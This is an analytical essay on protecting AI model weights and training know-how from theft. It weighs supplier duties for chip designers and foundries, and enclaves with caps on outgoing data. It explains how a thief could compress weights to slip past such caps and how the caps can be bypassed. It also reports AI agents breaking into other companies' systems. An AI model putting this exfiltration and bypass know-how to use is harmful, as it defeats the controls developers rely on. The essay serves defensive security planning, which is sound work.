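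Some of the most valuable insights about training models fit into a few sentences or lines of code. Stolen weights give a thief one working model, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

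Duties on chip companies do little to protect an AI laboratory's know-how. They might help where a chip designer's engineers learn the laboratory's methods while tuning software for it, but the laboratory's own staff know those methods too. If a developer secures its weights but neglects its know-how, a spy may steal the know-how instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights only at level 2, if it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

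### How secure AI developers are now

In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, though a few might have started on SL4 and some were much further behind. Ladish (2024), who had worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, gave the same range for most laboratories 15 months earlier in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, also as an informal estimate.

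There is no certification for RAND's security levels, so outsiders have little to check a developer's claims against. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026 and says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. On 2 November OpenAI announced that Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to test its defences. Neither the news report nor the announcement gives a RAND level for the company.

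The Hacktron break-in suggests that parts of OpenAI's network fell short of SL3 in July, since SL3 should withstand a much larger force than three researchers. It is weaker evidence about the security of the weights, which the company keeps elsewhere. In an essay for IFP, an American think tank, Nevo judged that AI systems were still years from being able to withstand hostile states.

### A worked example

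Suppose that in any one year a state attacker has a 10% chance of stealing a developer's weights through an insider, a 20% chance through the network and a 5% chance through a supplier. These figures are invented. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 31.6%

The table shows what happens if the developer closes the supplier route completely, first with ordinary defences elsewhere and then after cutting the insider and network risks to 1% each:

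| Defences | Supplier route | Theft within one year | Theft within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Open | 31.6% | 85% |
| Ordinary | Closed | 28% | 81% |
| Strong | Open | 6.9% | 30% |
| Strong | Closed | 2% | 10% |

Closing the supplier route removes about a ninth of the one-year risk when a developer's other defences are ordinary, and about 70% when they are strong. In percentage points, the reduction grows only from 3.6 to 4.9. The main difference is that a developer with ordinary defences can reduce its risk more by fixing other weaknesses first. Cutting its network risk from 20% to 1% would by itself lower the total from 31.6% to 15.4%.

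No duty would close the supplier route completely. If a duty halved the risk from that route, from 5% to 2.5%, the well-defended developer's total risk would fall from 6.9% to 4.4%.

This is a reason to give passwords and staff access priority over photomasks, but a developer should not wait to finish the first before starting on the second. It can improve its own network within months, while new protections in an accelerator take years. If it approached Nvidia only after closing every other route of attack, suppliers would be its largest remaining risk for those years.

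### When developers share a supplier

The example covers only one developer. Suppose five developers each face a 5% yearly chance of theft through a supplier. If each has its own supplier, the chance that all five lose their weights in the same year is about one in 3.2 million. If all five share a supplier and a break-in there exposes every customer, the chance is one in 20. The average number of thefts is the same in both cases, but with a shared supplier they all happen at once.

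Recent incidents show how this works on a smaller scale. In November 2026, GL.iNet, which makes routers and devices for controlling computers remotely, found that an attacker had used its cloud service to install malware on some customers' equipment. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), anyone who controlled one device on the service could send forged commands to any other whose hardware address they knew or guessed. Fireworks AI's second breach, on 24 October, began at an outside company that hosts its servers. UNN reports that the intruders reached tens of thousands of files, some containing data from Fireworks' customers.

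One route of attack can also make another easier. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the American F-35 fighter by first breaking into the project's less secure companies and using that access to enter others. An AI laboratory employee who revealed which firmware the servers run would make an attack through a supplier much easier to prepare.

Under the SL5 draft, laboratories should avoid depending on a single supplier for critical parts where they can. For example, data sent between a laboratory's sites must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose it. Laboratories can hardly do the same with accelerators, because so few companies make good ones. If they all depend on Nvidia, better protection of its signing key lowers the risk for all of them. The public benefit of protecting the key is therefore larger than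 any single developer would calculate, which strengthens the case for requiring it by law.

### Weight enclaves and bandwidth caps

The weight enclaves proposed by Thiergart and colleagues are a second barrier that should hold even after an attacker has got in. They sit inside the laboratory's protected network, which has no connection to the internet. The enclaves contain the machines that need direct access to the weights, such as those that train or run the model, and only approved, signed software may run on these machines. Researchers work outside the enclaves, where less sensitive models also run. Data passes between the two sides, but hardware at the boundary limits how much can leave the enclaves per second.

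A laboratory can stay under the limit by processing results before they leave. It can delete the model's intermediate reasoning, combine many results into one, or send out only an experiment plan for a less capable model to carry out.

The protection comes from simple arithmetic:

time to copy = size of the weights in bits ÷ bits allowed out per second

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 185 days at 1 megabit per second, but about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, a fast but ordinary speed for a data-centre connection.

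An attacker who compresses the weights first needs much less time. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that still runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, divided a model's weights into small groups and replaced each group with the closest match from a shared list of patterns. They then repeated the process on the remaining errors. After decompressing the copy, they trained it briefly to recover its abilities. They estimate that thieves could shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100:

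| Copy of the weights | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 27 minutes |
| 16 times smaller | 125 gigabytes | 12 days | 100 seconds |
| 100 times smaller | 20 gigabytes | 2 days | 16 seconds |

The evidence is much better for 16-fold compression than for 100-fold. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters by roughly 16 times, and after repair it lost only 1.6% on a broad test of knowledge. The repair used about 0.01% as much text as the original training. A model with seven billion parameters did worse, scoring 48.5 on the same test after it was compressed about tenfold and repaired with much less text. Its developer had reported about 70 for the original. The higher estimates rest on signs that larger models are easier to compress, and nobody has shown this for a leading model.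 A thief could also compress the weights less if the developer already stored them in fewer than two bytes each.

Even the smaller factor matters if the developer is relying mainly on noticing the theft in time. With an assumed 1% chance of detection each day, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing undetected, compared with about 89% for one who needs 12 days.

If a thief can compress the weights a hundredfold, the laboratory would have to lower the cap to 10 kilobits per second for the theft to take 185 days again. That allows about 200 English words per second, shared among all the model's users. However, text also compresses well, generally better than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes a layered system in which the most capable model gives only very short answers to questions from a weaker one, which then writes the full text. This would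 allow a much tighter cap but somewhat reduce the quality of the answers.

A service for the public needs a far looser limit on outgoing data. If 100 million people each received ten pages of text a day, the average flow would be almost 280 megabits per second, enough to move an uncompressed two-terabyte model out in about 16 hours. An attacker could rarely use the whole flow unnoticed, but its size shows why enclaves suit models that a laboratory keeps for its own research. The SL5 draft allows no connection between its protected network and the outside world.

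Brown and colleagues also tested defences within the model and preferred forensic watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a stolen copy as the developer's. A watermark could help a government prove who stole a model, but it does not prevent theft.

### What a cap cannot stop

A cap on outgoing data does little to prevent sabotage, because a saboteur mainly needs to get something into the system. A short command could delete a model, and a compromised accelerator could introduce small errors that waste months of training.

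Any practical cap on outbound data would still let through the few lines of code that describe a new training method. An employee can bypass the cap by physically carrying out a drive, and an intruder can use the model inside the enclave without taking the weights and send out only the answers.

The cap also depends on the supplier of the network device that enforces it. If that supplier ships the device with a back door, the cap may fail without anyone noticing. Supplier duties should therefore cover this device as strictly as they cover the accelerators.

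### Which duties protect weights most

A duty reduces the risk by the chance of theft through a route multiplied by the share of those thefts that the duty would prevent. On that basis, the designer's duties come first:

| Rank | Duty | Main reason | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip designers protect their signing keys and build in features such as memory isolation | One key can affect every chip in a model line, and the protections are well understood | New hardware features take years |
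| 2 | Foundries keep designs and masks unaltered | A hardware Trojan sits beneath the chip's other protections | Nobody can fully inspect a leading-edge chip |
| 3 | Equipment makers secure their machines and service access | An attacker could use a machine to enter a foundry | Many further steps separate the machine from the weights |

Server assemblers probably belong close behind the designers, because tampering with a management computer takes far less skill than altering a circuit.

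Suppose, again with invented figures, that attackers have a 2% chance each year of stealing weights through the designer's firmware and the same chance through the foundry. If good key custody and firmware checks would stop half of the thefts through firmware, they would cut the yearly risk by one percentage point. If better records and testing at the foundry would stop a tenth of the thefts through the foundry, they would cut it by 0.2 points. Theft through the foundry would have to be five times as likely for the foundry's duties to reduce the risk as much as the designer's.

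Known incidents suggest the same. Teenagers stole signing certificates from Nvidia in 2022. No altered accelerator is publicly known, though a careful alteration might well have gone unnoticed.

Experts' priorities are consistent with this order. The ten areas rated most important in the survey by Gekker and colleagues include confidential computing and a secure weight module, which both depend on hardware design. None of the ten is specific to foundries or equipment makers. The survey covered all of AI security, so it is weak evidence about how chip duties compare with one another.

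The order would be different for an attacker who only wanted to stop the supply of accelerators. It could also change as defences improve, because the most capable states have more reason to try the foundry once designers have protected their keys and firmware.

### Whether access to a foundry defeats everything else

The SL5 draft warns that a back door added during manufacture can bypass all other security mechanisms, which is an argument for putting foundries first. The warning is largely right within the chip, where a well-placed hardware Trojan could read the weights during computation even if the signing key were perfectly protected.

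A Trojan in an accelerator defeats the designer's protections, but the enclave still limits how fast it can send out the weights, because the cap on outgoing data is outside the chip. At 1 megabit per second, sending them takes days or months, as it would for any other attacker.

An attacker inside TSMC might try to alter the limiting device too, since the company also makes chips for network equipment. A device that passes 1 megabit per second does not need an advanced chip, so a laboratory could have the chip made on an old process at a different foundry. Old chips like those in the Bochum tests are also much easier to inspect than an accelerator. The laboratory could connect two such devices from different suppliers in series, as the draft already requires for encryption between sites.

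Foundry integrity therefore matters most to developers without an enclave, including anyone serving a model to the public. It also matters to anyone worried about sabotage, because the cap does not prevent it.

### Attackers with AI

RAND described its classes of attacker by their people, time and money. AI systems now do some of the work that used to require people. Thiergart mentioned that somebody used an OpenAI model in May 2025 to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. The Hacktron researchers used one of Anthropic's models to get into OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that many developers rely on for models and software, during a test of the agents.

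Criminals and spies also appear to be using AI in their attacks. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes an attack on web servers that collected more than 50,000 passwords, tokens and keys, an average of about 125 per victim. Hackaday reports that intruders are believed to have used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack system, to breach an unclassified American intelligence network. Early signs suggested that China was responsible. Neither case was a controlled test, so the accounts do not show how much the attackers could have done without AI.

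Supply-chain attacks that rely on software and stolen credentials will probably become easier first. A group that collects keys from hundreds of organisations may find that some belong to an AI developer's supplier, even if it wasn't targeting one. AI can also read stolen material quickly. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's code repository was so dense that it may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now sift through it. Agents could search a chip designer's firmware and design documents just as easily, so a criminal gang might find flaws that once took a state's analysts to find. The gang would also have longer to exploit hardware flaws, because they are slow to fix.

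AI helps much less with altering a photomask or intercepting a shipment, because those attacks still require physical access. It therefore mainly opens the firmware and document routes to weaker attackers, which is another reason to put designers' duties first.

Defenders can use the same tools, as OpenAI plans to do with Cathedral. Nevo warns in an essay for IFP that defenders usually adopt them more slowly, because they have to test and approve changes to important systems, while attackers can simply try the tools. The delay is likely to be longer in a chip factory, where even a routine patch can stop production.

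### Whether any company can withstand a state

Sceptics argue that a determined state will break in whatever a company does. Ladish said that advanced states can compromise almost any target. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property, yet China stole many of the plans. He pointed out that most state intrusions never become public, so the known cases understate the problem.

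Another objection is that AI companies will not adopt the measures they would need. Ladish guessed that SL5 might cost about a third of a company's budget. A company may agree that it needs isolated networks and trustworthy suppliers, then settle for something cheaper and call it equivalent. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

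Gekker and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that states pose threats no single company can handle, and the experts they surveyed ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority. Several of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories, and they disclose that it could profit from some of their recommendations. This conflict of interest gives less reason to doubt the top ranking than to doubt those recommendations, because only governments can provide deterrence.

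Security can still be worth having even if it eventually fails. Ladish himself stressed that attacks on well-defended targets are expensive. A previously unknown software flaw can cost millions of dollars to find, and using it risks revealing it, so even the best-funded intelligence services have to choose their targets. Thiergart estimated in 2025 that preparations for SL5 were about three years late, but she was sure that defenders could still make attacks much more expensive.

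Delay also reduces what a thief gains. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $125 million to match two years later. A theft delayed by two years would save the thief only an eighth as much. Delay helps less with a model that can automate AI research, because even a few months with a stolen copy could change who leads in AI.

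The IFP essay proposes that the American government also help protect model weights. Intelligence agencies would test important AI systems by attacking them every three months, and the government would build highly secure data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes, to find where someone could tamper with it. Thiergart doubts that there is time to move the supply chain to the United States, so she expects laboratories to need other controls to compensate for suppliers they cannot fully trust.

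The two sides disagree more about how long a company can hold out against a state, and what that time is worth, than about whether the state could eventually succeed. Duties on suppliers can lengthen that time. A rule that several people must approve every firmware signature will not stop a determined intelligence service, but it would force the service to recruit more people or find another way in, and each additional step gives someone a chance to notice.
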